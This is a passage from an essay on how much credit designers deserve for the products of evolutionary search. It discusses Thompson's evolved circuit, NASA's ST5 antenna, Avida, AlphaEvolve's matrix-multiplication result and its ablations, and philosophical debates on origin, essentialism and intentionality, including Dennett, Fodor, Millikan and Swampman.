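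Thompson used a corner of the chip with 10 × 10 cells and fixed the positions of the input and the output. A string of 1,800 binary digits described the cells' settings, which allows about 10^542 circuits. He started with 50 random strings. In each generation the best string survived unchanged, and the other 49 came from high-ranking parents by crossover and an average of 2.7 mutations per string. To score a circuit, the computer loaded it onto the chip, played five half-second bursts of a 1 kHz tone and five of a 10 kHz tone in random order, and measured the total output voltage during each burst. The score was proportional to |k1 × A − k2 × B|, where A is the sum of the readings for the 1 kHz bursts, B the sum for the 10 kHz bursts, and k1 and k2 are constants.

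Thompson arrived at this rule by trial and error. In earlier experiments, he had recorded only whether the output was above or below the threshold between the chip's two logic levels, and the search failed. When he set k1 and k2 to 1, the search got stuck on useless circuits that copied their input to their output, because small effects in the measurement gave them a score above zero. He adjusted the constants until such a circuit scored zero. The two values he settled on differ by less than 1 per cent.

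None of the 50 starting circuits could do the task, and the best produced a constant 5 volts whatever the input. After 220 generations, the best circuit was mostly copying its input. By generation 3,500, its output looked perfect on an oscilloscope, and the last stray spikes disappeared around generation 4,100. The run took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on another project.

Thompson then ran what amounts to an ablation of the finished circuit. A program held randomly chosen cells at a constant value and left each one fixed if the circuit still worked. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of these had no connected path to the output, yet the circuit got worse when their values were fixed. He suggested that they acted through the power supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling, but did not establish which. Digital designers normally exclude such effects by treating each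 cell as an on-off switch. Otherwise they would have to solve equations for every piece of metal and silicon in the circuit.

Thompson's scoring rule was essential, but it did not contain the design. Nothing in the rule concerned unconnected cells, and he could not fully explain their role even after the search had produced a circuit that used them. The chip also contributed, because the solution had come to depend on slight peculiarities of one patch of silicon, which neither Thompson nor the manufacturer had specified. When he loaded the same string into another part of the chip, its score fell by about 7 per cent. A different member of the final population was almost perfect there, and 100 more generations restored perfect performance. The circuit worked over the 10°C temperature range that had occurred during the run, but it faltered when he put a light bulb near the chip or opened the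 laboratory windows on a cool evening.

### The ST5 antenna

On 22 March 2006 NASA launched the three satellites of its Space Technology 5 mission, which carried an antenna designed by evolutionary search. According to *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the engineers used two algorithms with different representations and fitness functions. Hornby, Lohn and Linden explain that one evolved a branching set of construction instructions and the other a list of numbers. The team built the best antenna from each, and both outperformed one that the mission's antenna contractor had designed by hand.

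A change in the spacecraft's orbit then changed the requirements for the antenna. Lohn and colleagues made only minimal changes to the algorithms, mostly in the fitness functions. Within a month they had evolved two new antennas, built prototypes and tested them. NASA approved one of the new designs for the mission. At the time, the team considered these antennas the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

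The change of orbit came close to a controlled experiment on the designer's contribution, because the algorithms stayed nearly the same while the engineers specified different requirements, and the result was a different antenna. The comparison with the contractor's hand-made antenna, which was meant for the same mission, is evidence that the search also contributed. This is only one comparison, and the contractor might have done better with more time.

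Hornby, Globus and colleagues, who also evolved antennas at NASA, argue that designing antennas by hand is slow and laborious and requires expert knowledge. The quick redesign for ST5 suggests that the search can take over much of that labour, although someone still had to turn the mission's needs into a score.

### Rewards for simpler steps in Avida

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), the biologist Richard Lenski and his colleagues tested how much a search depends on rewards for intermediate steps. They used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves with occasional errors and compete for processor time. The first program could copy itself but could not perform any logic functions. The hardest function the team rewarded was EQU, which compares two strings of binary digits and outputs a 1 wherever they match. The only logical instruction available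 was NAND, which outputs a 0 if both inputs are 1 and a 1 otherwise. EQU needs at least five NAND operations, plus instructions that move the intermediate results to the right places.

The team also rewarded eight simpler functions. A program that performed a function needing n NAND operations received 2^n times as much processor time, so it could copy itself faster. This multiplier ranged from 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for EQU. EQU evolved in 23 of 50 populations under these rewards, but in none of 50 other populations where the team rewarded only EQU. If the rewards for simpler functions had made no difference, the chance that all 23 successes would fall in the first group would be about 1 in 230 million.

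This supports Toffoli's theoretical argument, about evolving a camera, that a designer may have to reward intermediate stages. But the rewards in Avida specified the design in much less detail than rewards for his lens, shutter and box would. When the team stopped rewarding particular simpler functions, EQU could still evolve, so no single stage was essential. The rewards also did not specify how a program should combine its instructions. In the line of descent that the team studied most closely, EQU depended on a mutation that was harmful when it first appeared, so the designers' rewards cannot have favoured it then.

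### Results that nobody wanted

Sometimes a search satisfies the fitness function but defeats its purpose. Joel Lehman, Jeff Clune and many colleagues collected researchers' accounts of such cases in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, first released in 2018.

In one experiment, Westley Weimer used evolutionary search to repair faulty programs. One program was supposed to sort a list of numbers, and the tests checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. The search produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained no numbers in the wrong order.

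In another experiment, Peter Krčah wanted simulated creatures that could jump. He first scored each creature by the maximum height of its centre of gravity, and the search produced very tall creatures that did not jump. He then changed the rule to measure how high a creature lifted the block that had started closest to the ground. This time a tall creature scored well by toppling over head first, which swung its foot into the air.

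These outputs are hard to attribute to the designer's ideas. Krčah intended a jump both times, and he wrote the second rule to try to exclude the first result. Marks's objection to the collection, that the programmers' code allowed all of these results, is true here, but it does not make toppling over Krčah's idea. The stories show more clearly that a designer can be responsible for a mistake. Weimer's tests did not compare the output with the original list, and people had to notice and correct the omission.

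Lehman and his colleagues chose the stories because they were surprising, so we cannot tell from the collection how often searches behave this way. Researchers also have less reason to submit runs that went as expected. Surprise depends, too, on what the designer anticipated, and a designer who had heard about Weimer's empty list would probably write a better test.

### What AlphaEvolve found and what people gave it

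In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, language models propose the changes to each program. In a diagram in *AlphaEvolve* (2025), Novikov, Vũ and colleagues assign the question "What?" to a human and "How?" to the system. The user supplies a starting program, marks the parts that may change, and writes an evaluator that tests and scores each candidate. The user can also add instructions, equations or research papers. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the model as the source of variation and the evaluator as the fitness function.

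The best-known result is in the multiplication of matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. The ordinary method for two 4 × 4 matrices uses 64 multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method for 2 × 2 matrices that uses seven multiplications instead of eight, and applying it twice handles the 4 × 4 case with 7 × 7 = 49. AlphaEvolve found a method with 48. The reduction grows with matrix size, because a computer can divide a large matrix into blocks and use the same method at every level. A 4 × 4 method with N multiplications needs about n^(log4 N) multiplications for n × n matrices, so the exponent falls from about 2.807 to 2.792. For 1,024 × 1,024 matrices, which have five levels, AlphaEvolve's method uses about 10 per cent fewer multiplications than Strassen's.

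AlphaEvolve found this method indirectly, by evolving a program that searched for such methods. People wrote the program's starting version, which used a standard form of gradient descent. Novikov and colleagues show the changes that AlphaEvolve made across 15 mutations, including random noise to widen the search and a penalty for large values.

Some of these changes follow from what people asked for. The evaluator rounded every entry to the nearest whole or half number to ensure that a method was exactly right, and the prompt included a request for solutions close to whole numbers. One of the evolved changes, written by a model, serves the aim people had set by penalizing entries that are far from whole or half numbers. The printed starting code already handled complex numbers, which involve the square root of −1, and the 48-multiplication method used them.

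Mathematicians soon improved the method. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2025), in *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications*, removed the complex numbers. They found a transformation that kept the method valid and the number of multiplications the same, but left only fractions and whole numbers. Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic (2026), in *A more accurate rational non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices*, then produced a version with smaller rounding errors but somewhat more operations. This improvement also came partly from automated search, which took random steps among equivalent methods.

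Other sources qualify the claim that AlphaEvolve made the first improvement in 56 years. Both papers by Dumas and colleagues mention an earlier announcement of a similar result, and *Complex to Rational Fast Matrix Multiplication* (2026) credits Kaporin with a 2024 method that uses complex numbers and 48 multiplications. It proves that every equivalent of Kaporin's method needs complex numbers. AlphaEvolve's method has an equivalent that doesn't, so the two methods are not equivalent. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* nevertheless credits AlphaEvolve with the first method of this kind, and gives 48 as the best count known.

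*About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result*, a post on a forum for users of the mathematics program Maple, points out that Abraham Waksman's 1970 method needs only 46 multiplications. The method requires that a × b equals b × a, which is true of numbers but not of matrices, so it cannot handle a large matrix block by block. Novikov and colleagues acknowledge that methods with this limitation exist.

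The team also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result on about 75 per cent of them and beat it on about 20 per cent. Most of the new discoveries were on problems suggested by the mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao, who also advised on how to present them to the system.

That advice may be a large part of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months revising their goals as they discovered hidden constraints and learned which rewards guided the system towards valid solutions. Krčah similarly learned what his rule rewarded by seeing the creatures it produced. Earlier runs of the search may therefore help shape the fitness function that finally works, although a person writes it.

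### Evolution or repeated sampling

If a language model proposes the changes, selection might add little, because the model may be able to write a good program in one attempt. Prompting it many times and keeping the best answer would then work just as well. Novikov and colleagues tested this on matrix multiplication and on a problem about how many spheres can touch a central sphere of the same size. They compared the complete system with a "No evolution" version, which gave the models the same starting program every time instead of the improved ones.

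The complete system did better on both problems. It also did better than a version without background information in the prompt. On matrix multiplication alone, the team tried three other restrictions, and each made the results worse:

- using only a single small model
- switching off the step in which a model suggests improvements to the prompts
- allowing changes to just one part of the program, the loss function

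These figures are averages over three runs. The system's developers did the testing themselves, on two problems for which they already had good results.

Comparisons between complete systems that all use evolution do not show whether repeated sampling would have done as well. *CodeEvolve* (2025), for example, introduces an open-source system of the same type as AlphaEvolve, which matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. With equal budgets, it also outperformed two other open-source systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, on six of nine.

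Evolution probably helps more on some problems than on others. Restarting from the same program each time should hurt results most when a good solution needs many successive changes, such as the 15 mutations behind AlphaEvolve's matrix program. It should matter less when a model can reach a good solution in one step. If repeated sampling works as well as evolution, there is little reason to credit cumulative selection, and more of the credit may belong to the model and to the people whose code and writing it was trained on.

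The "No evolution" version still involves some selection, because somebody keeps the best result at the end. The ablation therefore compares one round of selection with many. Typing 28 fresh characters at every attempt differs from running the Weasel program in the same way. None of the published ablations of AlphaEvolve replaced the models with random mutations, so they do not show how much selection would have achieved without the knowledge encoded in the models.

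### How far an ablation can go

An ablation measures how much a result depends on one part when everything else stays the same. For the reasons Lewontin gave, this amount is not the part's share of the result, and it may change when another part changes. Suppose the complete system scores 10, the version without evolution scores 4, and the version with a small model scores 5. Removing evolution lowers the complete system's score by 6 points, but these scores don't show how much it would lower the score of the version with a small model.

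Novikov and colleagues tested three of these four combinations, but not the small model without evolution. That score is needed to tell how much evolution's contribution depends on the model. If the small model scored 0 without evolution, evolution would add 5 points to its score and 6 to the full set's, so the contribution would hardly depend on the model. If it scored 4, evolution would add only 1 point to its score, and most of evolution's benefit would depend on having better models.

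The result of removing a part also depends on what replaces it. Thompson's search failed when he set his two constants to 1 and succeeded when he changed their ratio by less than 1 per cent. Measuring contribution by what is lost would credit that adjustment with the entire circuit, though nobody would say that Thompson designed the circuit by adjusting two numbers. In Avida, EQU evolved in none of 50 populations when the team removed the rewards for simpler functions. Removing mutation would also have prevented EQU, because the first program would have kept making exact copies of itself.

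Experimenters cannot remove the fitness function, because a genetic algorithm needs one to run. They can only replace it, as the ST5 team did when the orbit changed. Ablations are therefore least able to measure the effect of the fitness function, which is the designer's largest contribution.

People who assign credit also consider facts that an ablation (a rerun with one part missing) cannot establish, such as whether Krčah wanted a jump, whether Thompson had thought of using unconnected cells, and whether a mathematician had published the method first. But an ablation can refute a specific claim about how an output came about. If a company says its evolutionary method found a new design, but plain sampling from the same model finds equally good designs with the same resources, the company has no good reason to credit the evolution. It may still deserve credit for the evaluator.

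## Causal essentialism: whether a thing's origin fixes what it is

Someone who learns that a program evolved may conclude that it is a different kind of thing from one a person wrote, and perhaps that only one of them could have a mind. Nobody seems to have used the term "causal essentialism" for this view in debates about evolutionary search. In metaphysics, the term refers to a thesis about properties such as electric charge. Psychologists use similar words for a common belief that a hidden cause makes a thing what it is. Both differ from origin essentialism, the view that an individual thing could not have had a different origin. None of these ideas implies that an evolved program must differ in its abilities from one written by hand.

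### Properties and their powers

Properties give causal powers to the things that have them. For example, being spherical enables a thing to roll, and being hot enables it to melt ice (Hawthorne, 2001, *Causal Structuralism*). Philosophers disagree about whether a property could have given things different powers. According to *The Nature of Properties* (Wang, 2016), causal essentialists hold that a property has its causal role essentially, and quidditists deny this.

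The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transworld Identity of Properties* illustrates the dispute with electrons, which repel other negatively charged things. For a causal essentialist, a property that did not have this effect would not be the property of being an electron. On this view, there is nothing more to a property than the powers it confers, so a property G is the same as a property F if and only if G has F's complete causal role. Sydney Shoemaker defended a view of this kind in 1980, and Alexander Bird later defended a related one.

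Quidditists think a property has an identity apart from its powers. On this view, two possible worlds could match in every causal fact and still differ in which properties play which roles. For example, mass might do in one world what charge does in the other.

Each view has its difficulties. Sider, in *Quidditism vs causal essentialism*, quotes Chris Swoyer's complaint that if a property's place in the laws of nature is a brute fact, neutrons might have had a positive charge, and it is only a coincidence that they do not. Wang (2019), in *The Essences of Fundamental Properties*, raises a puzzle that affects causal essentialists. A thing seems to depend on whatever is part of its essence. If the essence of negative charge includes how it interacts with positive charge, negative charge would depend on positive charge, but a fundamental property is not supposed to depend on anything else. Azzano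 (2014), in *What Is the Nature of Properties?*, suspects that essentialists may be unable to avoid the kind of primitive qualities they reject.

This dispute is about what a property enables a thing to do, and it does not concern who or what made the thing.

### Two identical programs

The philosophers in this debate write about electrons, so applying their thesis to evolved software is an inference. Suppose a programmer writes a robot's controller by hand, and a genetic algorithm independently produces exactly the same program. Engineers load the two copies onto identical computers in identical robots. Any input will have the same effect on both robots, and the same fault in the same place would disrupt both in the same way.

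Causal essentialism gives no ground for granting a mind only to the robot with the handwritten program. If having a mind gives a thing causal powers, and there is nothing more to a property than its powers, then either both robots have minds or neither does, because they have the same powers. Causal essentialism doesn't settle which. John Searle, for example, thinks a mind requires causal powers like those of the brain, and if computers lack these powers, neither robot has a mind.

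The two programs differ in one property, since only one of them evolved, but this history gives the evolved program no extra power. Similarly, a bed in which a king once slept supports a sleeper no better than an identical bed. A critic could still hold that a mind depends on its history as well as its powers. Some theories of meaning imply this, and philosophers test them with Swampman, an exact copy of a man that forms by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Anyone who denies a mind to only one of the programs needs an argument from a theory of that kind, because causal essentialism does not supply one.

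Quidditism would not help the critic much either. It may allow two things with the same powers to differ in some hidden property, but it gives no reason to think that handwritten programs have that property and evolved ones lack it. No experiment could detect the difference, because experiments detect a property only through its effects.

Having the same causal powers is a stricter condition than behaving the same way. Block's lookup table and a human speaker could give the same replies for an hour, but they would respond differently to damage. Deleting one conversation from the table would leave the others intact, whereas a speaker who lost her grasp of the past tense would make mistakes in many conversations. Even identical programs may have different powers if the hardware differs slightly. Thompson's evolved circuit worked less well on another part of the same chip, and its history explains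 why it was so sensitive to the difference.

Origin can still be useful evidence about a program or circuit that nobody has fully examined. An engineer who learns that a circuit evolved on a single chip has a reason to try it on other chips and at other temperatures. Once she knows how it would behave in every condition, she can learn nothing more about its powers from its origin.

### Kripke on origins

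Saul Kripke defended origin essentialism in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. He argued that Queen Elizabeth II could not have had different parents. A woman with other parents might have looked like her and become queen, but she would have been a different woman. He made a similar claim about a wooden table. A carpenter could have made a table that looked just like it from another block of wood, but it would not have been the same table.

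Kripke's claim is about which individual a thing is, and it does not follow that a thing's origin fixes its abilities. Two tables made from different trees can bear the same weight. Abilities can also vary when the origin stays the same. Kripke thought that Aristotle could have lived without going into philosophy. He would still have been Aristotle, with the same parents, but without the skills that made him famous.

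A thing's origin often affects its abilities. Children inherit genes from their parents, and a table made of rotten wood may collapse. But these are ordinary causal effects, which people discover by studying genes and wood. Even if a table could not have come from another tree, no one can infer from this how much weight it can carry.

Kripke's examples were people and ordinary objects, so applying origin essentialism to the two robots is again an inference. If his view covers individual copies of programs, the evolved copy could not have been written by hand. A handwritten copy would have been a different individual, though it could have had all the same abilities. If we instead identify a program by its text, the two laboratories independently reached the same program. Either laboratory could have produced it without the other, so neither origin is essential to it.

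Origin may matter more for what kind of thing an artifact is. Guengoer (2023) distinguishes the essence of a kind from the essence of an individual, and defines artifact essentialism as the view that every artifact belongs to its kind because of some essence. Candidates for this essence include how people use artifacts of that kind and why they keep making them. Someone might also think that an object is a teapot only if its maker meant it to be one. Then an evolved vessel that nobody meant to be a teapot would not be one, even if it poured tea just as well.

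### What people believe about origins

Many people classify things by their origins. Psychologists call the underlying habit of thought psychological essentialism. *Illusory Essences* defines it as two connected beliefs: that people discover certain categories instead of inventing them, and that an internal essence causes things to belong to these categories and to share so many features. The anthropology article *All the Difference in the World* notes that Susan Gelman, who studies essentialism in children, separates the claim that essences exist from the claim that people represent the world as if they did. Psychological essentialism is a finding about how people represent the world.

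*Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* reports an experiment in which Gelman and Henry Wellman told preschool children about a kangaroo that grew up among goats. The children consistently said it would be good at hopping and not at climbing, so they based their prediction on the animal's birth and ignored its upbringing. This is reasonable, because kangaroos inherit the legs that let them hop.

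People's beliefs about artifacts concern purposes more than hidden substances. According to *Ancestry inferences from DNA testing results*, people often assume that a category has an essence without knowing what it is. They may suppose that the essence is a material, as with gold, or a purpose, as with a hammer. Kelemen and Carey, in *The Essence of Artifacts*, argue that adults take an artifact's essence to be the function its designer intended. On their view, a mug used to hold pencils is still a mug because it was designed to hold coffee.

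Matan and Carey (2001), in *Developmental changes within the core of artifact concepts*, tested the importance of original function in three experiments. They described an object made for one purpose, such as making tea, but now used for another, such as watering flowers. Participants had to say whether it was a teapot or a watering can. In the first experiment, which repeated a 1995 study by Hall, adults relied more on the original function than the current one, so they tended to call the object a teapot.

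Other results are less favourable to this theory. Malt and Johnson described a rubber sphere with a large suction cup, pulled by a team of dolphins, that manufacturers sold for carrying people over water. Participants did not judge it to be a boat, although they knew it was intended to do what boats do. Kelemen and Carey reply that participants probably doubted that anyone would design such a thing for that purpose, since better boats are available. This may be right, but it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can explain an unfavourable result by supposing that participants did not believe the story.

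In four experiments, Barbara Malt and Steven Sloman (2007) gave people short stories about objects and asked which names were acceptable. The answers depended on both the maker's intention and the context of the conversation. When other participants were asked what such an object *really* was, their preference for the maker's name for the object was stronger, but not in every type of story, and context still affected the answers. Malt and Sloman concluded that a maker's intention is an important part of how people think about an object, but not an essence that puts it in a category. Bloom's reply, *More than words* (2007), defended his own theory, which they had criticised.

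The effect of the designer's intention also depends on the question. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) ran two experiments with four- and six-year-olds. When asked what an object was for, the children favoured neither its intended use nor its current use. When asked what the same objects were, they followed the designer's intention, but only if the current use was one person's habit and not a common practice.

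### Whether these beliefs explain the credit given to designers

A habit of classifying artifacts by their maker's intention might help explain why people credit designers with evolved outputs. A reader who learns that NASA engineers wanted an antenna and that their search produced one may think of it as the engineers' idea. This is a conjecture, because the experiments asked people what objects were or what they were for, not who deserved credit. Psychologists could test it by telling one group that engineers drew an antenna and another that a search evolved the same antenna, then asking both how much credit the engineers deserve.

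If the conjecture is right, the habit may mislead people about evolved outputs in particular. Kelemen and Carey say that a mug's intended function explains its form, because the designer gave it a closed bottom and an open top so that it could hold coffee. With most familiar artifacts, the person who wanted the function also worked out the form. In an evolutionary search, a person can choose the function while the search produces the form. Someone who reasons about Thompson's circuit as if it were a mug will credit him with its use of unconnected cells, which he had not planned.

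*Artifacts and Essentialism* (Gelman, 2013) describes another way an object's history affects people's judgements. People value particular objects, such as the real *Mona Lisa* or a worn childhood blanket, for their past, and would not value a perfect copy in the same way. Gelman distinguishes this from the idea that a maker's intention determines an artifact's category. Valuing objects for their past may also lead people to credit designers, since a famous engineer's connection with an object may make it seem more fully hers.

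Neither habit fully explains what people say about credit. IBM's chief executive, for example, called Deep Blue the world's best chess player, even though its designers' intentions were obvious.

Explaining why people credit designers does not show whether designers deserve the credit. If people would credit the designer of an evolved antenna whether or not she deserved it, their doing so is not evidence that she does. The habit could still lead them to a true conclusion, but it supports that conclusion only where it is reliable. Children who predict a kangaroo's abilities from its parentage are usually right, because inheritance shapes an animal's body. People who infer from a designer's goal that she worked out the design are usually right about mugs, but they have much less reason to trust the inference when a search produced the form.

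### Whether an output shows where it came from

Nobody could tell from their code which of the two identical programs had evolved. In *On the Origin of Samples*, Yampolskiy (2016) argues that a similar problem affects the attribution of samples in general. He imagines a laboratory with 50 naturally evolved organisms and 50 engineered ones, and asks whether scientists could tell which were which. He suggests giving the task to alien scientists on another planet, so that they couldn't rely on knowledge of life on Earth.

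He treats each sample as a string of binary digits and asks what type of algorithm produced it. With unlimited computing resources, an evolutionary algorithm could eventually produce any string. An engineered algorithm could reproduce the statistical patterns of evolved samples, or include evolution as one of its steps. Since either type of algorithm could have produced a given sample, an investigator who has only the sample can never be completely certain of its origin.

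The argument depends on several assumptions:

- The algorithms have no limit on time or computing power.
- Both origins are equally likely beforehand, so investigators cannot prefer evolution as the simpler hypothesis.
- Each sample stands alone, without fossils or related samples.
- Nobody observed the process that produced it.

Yampolskiy adds that familiar clues to a thing's origin can be explained by either evolution or design. Shared DNA is evidence that one species descended from another, but Windows NT and Windows XP also share code, because engineers reused it. Leftover features also occur in both evolved and designed things, such as the wings of flightless birds and the ashtrays that aeroplanes kept after smoking was banned.

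These examples show that both explanations are possible, not that they are equally likely. Suppose readable comments appear in one in ten engineered programs and, by chance, in one in a billion evolved programs. If both origins were equally likely beforehand, a program with a comment is 100 million times more likely to be engineered than evolved. Yampolskiy accepts that investigators can estimate probabilities, and he lists signs of engineering such as watermarks, programmers' comments and messages in DNA. But engineers can remove these signs, so their absence is much weaker evidence.

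He also suggests looking for parts that evolution could not have produced because every simpler version would have reduced fitness. Whether any exist in organisms is an open question. A single harmful step does not prove that evolution could not have produced a part, because evolution got past one in the Avida experiment.

Even if investigators could answer Yampolskiy's question, that would not settle who deserves credit for the output of a genetic algorithm. He counts a sample as engineered if an intentional agent contributed anything to it, so every output of an ordinary genetic algorithm would count as engineered, however little the algorithm's designers knew about it.

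People who run a search can usually avoid the problem by keeping records. Yampolskiy agrees that anyone who observes the process at work can be certain what it was. He illustrates the loss of such knowledge with a planet that humans have settled with self-reproducing robots. After many generations, no robot has direct knowledge of its makers, and a "Robot Darwin" persuades the others that they evolved. The robots' ability to adapt supports the theory, but a surviving record of the mission would have shown that it was wrong.

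The same reasoning has a consequence for minds that Yampolskiy does not draw. If a program's origin determined whether it had a mind, investigators could not settle the matter by examining the running program and would have to consult its records. This is possible, because some facts do depend on history alone. A perfect forgery of a banknote differs from a genuine note only in who printed it. But a banknote's history matters because a legal system makes it matter, and someone who thinks that minds also depend on history would have to explain what makes history matter for minds.

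## Whose purposes an evolved product serves

Some philosophers think history matters for minds because it gives their parts purposes. On this view, a brain state is about rain partly because of what that state is for. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. A road sign with a picture of a deer is about deer only because people use it as a warning, so it has derived intentionality. A thing with original intentionality is about something in its own right, and many philosophers think human thoughts have this and artifacts do not. If they are right, an evolved controller could serve its designer's or user's purposes but could never have its own.

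### The coin detector and the robot

Dennett rejected this contrast between people and artifacts in 1987. His first example was the coin detector in an American soft-drink machine. A quarter puts the detector into a certain state, and the machine accepts the coin. A worthless metal disc of the right size and weight has the same effect. Accepting the disc is a mistake only because the machine's designers, owners and users wanted quarters. Nothing inside the detector makes it a detector of quarters rather than of quarters and discs.

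Dennett then imagined the same machine in Panama. American mints had struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same metal as US quarters, and ordinary vending machines could not tell the two coins apart. In Panama the detector works as before, but now accepting an American quarter is the mistake. Dennett thought the meaning of the machine's first acceptance of a quarter-balboa depended on how the machine had arrived. If the local Pepsi-Cola franchise-holder chose it because it could detect quarter-balboas, it correctly identifies the first one it accepts. If somebody shipped it there by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, but later ones will mean something once people notice that the machine is useful.

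The philosopher Jerry Fodor had told Dennett that such machines were irrelevant to the study of minds, because artifacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett answered by describing a more sophisticated artifact. Suppose you want to see the year 2401 and must sleep in a capsule until then. You build a giant robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid danger. Since you will be asleep, the robot has to make its own plans, and it may have to bargain with other people's robots. Some of its plans may be bad, and another robot might even persuade it to abandon you. On Fodor's view, its intentionality would still derive entirely from its job of protecting you.

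Dawkins had described living things as "survival machines" for their genes. Dennett argued that we are related to natural selection as the robot is to its owner. We exist because our ancestors' bodies were good at passing on genes, yet we can ignore that goal and choose others. If the robot's intentionality is derived, then so is ours. Anyone who replies that ours is still real accepts that derived intentionality can be real, and so cannot dismiss the robot's intentionality just because it is derived.

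This argument removes the objection that a controller lacks purposes merely because a designer set up the search that produced it. But it does not show that the controller has any. Dennett's comparison with people is persuasive because his robot plans, learns from errors and monitors its own states. Mitchell's string of 200 digits, which a robot follows to cross a room, is more like the coin detector.

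The argument also has an unwelcome consequence, which Dennett accepted. When two accounts of what the coin detector is for fit equally well, there is no further fact about what its state means. He thought the same was true of our own thoughts. Many people find this hard to believe, because they seem to know directly what they mean by a word like "plus".

### A source without a mind

Fodor replied to Dennett that we cannot derive our purposes from natural selection, because it has no mind and so wants nothing. The robot can derive its purposes from its owner because the owner wanted something.

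Dennett agreed that natural selection represents nothing, but thought that it could still be the source of purposes. *Darwin's "Strange Inversion of Reasoning"* (2009) compares a lobster trap with the sieve that a caddis fly larva uses to collect food from water. The two have similar features for similar reasons. Trap-makers understood most of the reasons for the trap's features, and one patent application sets them out, but nobody ever thought of the reasons for the sieve's features, which Dennett calls "free-floating rationales". A cuckoo chick gets more food by pushing its host's eggs out of the nest, and this explains the behaviour even though the chick doesn't know it. Dennett also thought that the original source of purposes had to be mindless. If every purpose came from an earlier mind, that mind's purposes would need a source too, and the explanation would never end.

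Fodor's objection weakens Dennett's argument. Deriving a purpose from someone normally means that they had it first, and a free-floating rationale is only a benefit that explains why a trait exists. But if Fodor is right that our intentionality is original, then a mindless process has produced beings with original intentionality, and we cannot rule it out in evolved programs just because a genetic algorithm has no mind.

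An evolved program also differs from an animal because somebody with a mind set up the search. The dweebs in Marks's swarm could derive the purpose of staying alive from him and Thompson, who wanted the swarm to last, but not the purpose of sacrificing one member, which neither of them had thought of.

### What the scores favoured and what the designer wanted

The philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander explain purposes without referring to a mind. On their account, a trait's function is the effect for which natural selection favoured it in the past. Philosophers call this its etiological function. Hearts make a noise as well as pumping blood, but animals have hearts now because pumping helped earlier animals survive, so the function of a heart is to pump. As *Evolutionary Causation and Teleosemantics* (2023) explains, this account allows for malfunction. A diseased heart still has the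 function of pumping, because its history has not changed.

Teleosemantics extends the account to meaning. Frogs snap at small dark things that fly past. If a state in the frog's brain exists because it helped earlier frogs catch flies, its function is to signal flies, and flies are what it means. When an experimenter throws a lead pellet and the frog swallows it, the signal is false. A theory based only on what causes the signal would have trouble explaining the error, since pellets cause the signal as reliably as flies do.

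The definition applies easily to a genetic algorithm. A component of an evolved controller has the function of doing X if earlier versions of it did X during the run and the search kept them because doing X raised their scores. This definition does not depend on what the designer wanted, and a component's function can differ from the designer's intention. Krčah, for example, wanted simulated creatures that jump, but his second scoring rule favoured tall ones that swung their lowest block into the air by toppling over.

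On the etiological account, the long body of such a creature is for lifting its lowest block during a fall, because that effect raised the scores. Krčah intended the creature to jump, and by that standard it failed. Both views rest on real history, the first on what happened in the run and the second on why Krčah started it. They conflict only if the long body can have just one purpose.

People can give an output another purpose after the run by choosing it for a particular use. If a museum picked the toppling creature to show visitors how a scoring rule can go wrong, the creature would gain that purpose, much as the coin detector gained a new one in Panama. The purposes of NASA's ST5 antenna did not conflict, because the scores rewarded what the engineers wanted and the mission team chose the antenna for the same reason.

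An etiological function also need not benefit the thing that has it. A working heart usually helps its animal, but a high score only got Krčah's creatures copied, and nothing went well or badly for them. We can therefore say what the long body is for without supposing that the creature wanted anything.

### Light or charger

*Making AI Intelligible* (2024) summarises another objection, which Fodor published in 1990. If the flies around a frog are the only small, dark, flying things there, selection for catching flies has the same results as selection for catching small, dark, flying things. The frog's history therefore does not seem to settle which of the two its brain state means.

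The problem also arises for robots. Suppose an engineer evolves a controller to bring a robot to a charging station, and in every trial the station stands under a lamp. The search produces a component that responds to light and steers the robot towards it. In a new building, the robot drives to a sunny window and runs out of power. The component's response was wrong if it means "charger", but if it means "light", it was correct and the fault lies in the rest of the controller.

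Millikan and Neander disagree about such cases. Millikan would say the signal here means "charger", because it was useful to the rest of the system only if a charger was there. Neander would say it means "light", because the detector was built to respond to light. Dennett would say no further fact settles which is right. The engineer's wishes are a reason to choose "charger", but on an etiological account they matter only as far as they affected the run.

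Fodor later used a similar argument against evolutionary theory. He argued that a breeder can select animals for one trait and not for another that always accompanies it, because the breeder can think of the two separately, but that natural selection cannot make this distinction. Fodor accepted that species descend from earlier species with changes, but Dennett reports that he no longer thought natural selection explained any of their features.

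This argument is easier to answer for a genetic algorithm. The fitness function is an explicit rule, so we know whether it counted charge or brightness, and an engineer can repeat the run with the lamp away from the charger. If components that respond to light then disappear, the search had kept them only because light led to the charger. Millikan and Neander could accept this explanation of why the components survived and still disagree about whether they mean "light" or "charger".

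### Swampman

If meaning depends on history, then something without a history should have no thoughts. The philosopher Donald Davidson introduced an example, Swampman, in 1987. In his thought experiment, lightning destroys Davidson's body and turns a dead tree into his exact double, which walks home, greets his friends and seems to go on writing his articles. Davidson thought the double could not recognise his friends, because it had never met them, and would mean nothing by its words.

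The etiological account leads to the same verdict and also implies that Swampman's heart does not have the function of pumping blood, because selection never favoured any part of him for anything. *Making AI Intelligible* calls the lack of content in such a creature an arguably bad result. If Swampman had a heart attack, a doctor would treat him like anybody else and say that his heart was failing. Swampman would describe his pain in the words Davidson would have used. People who find this convincing conclude that thoughts depend on the present state of a body and not on its past.

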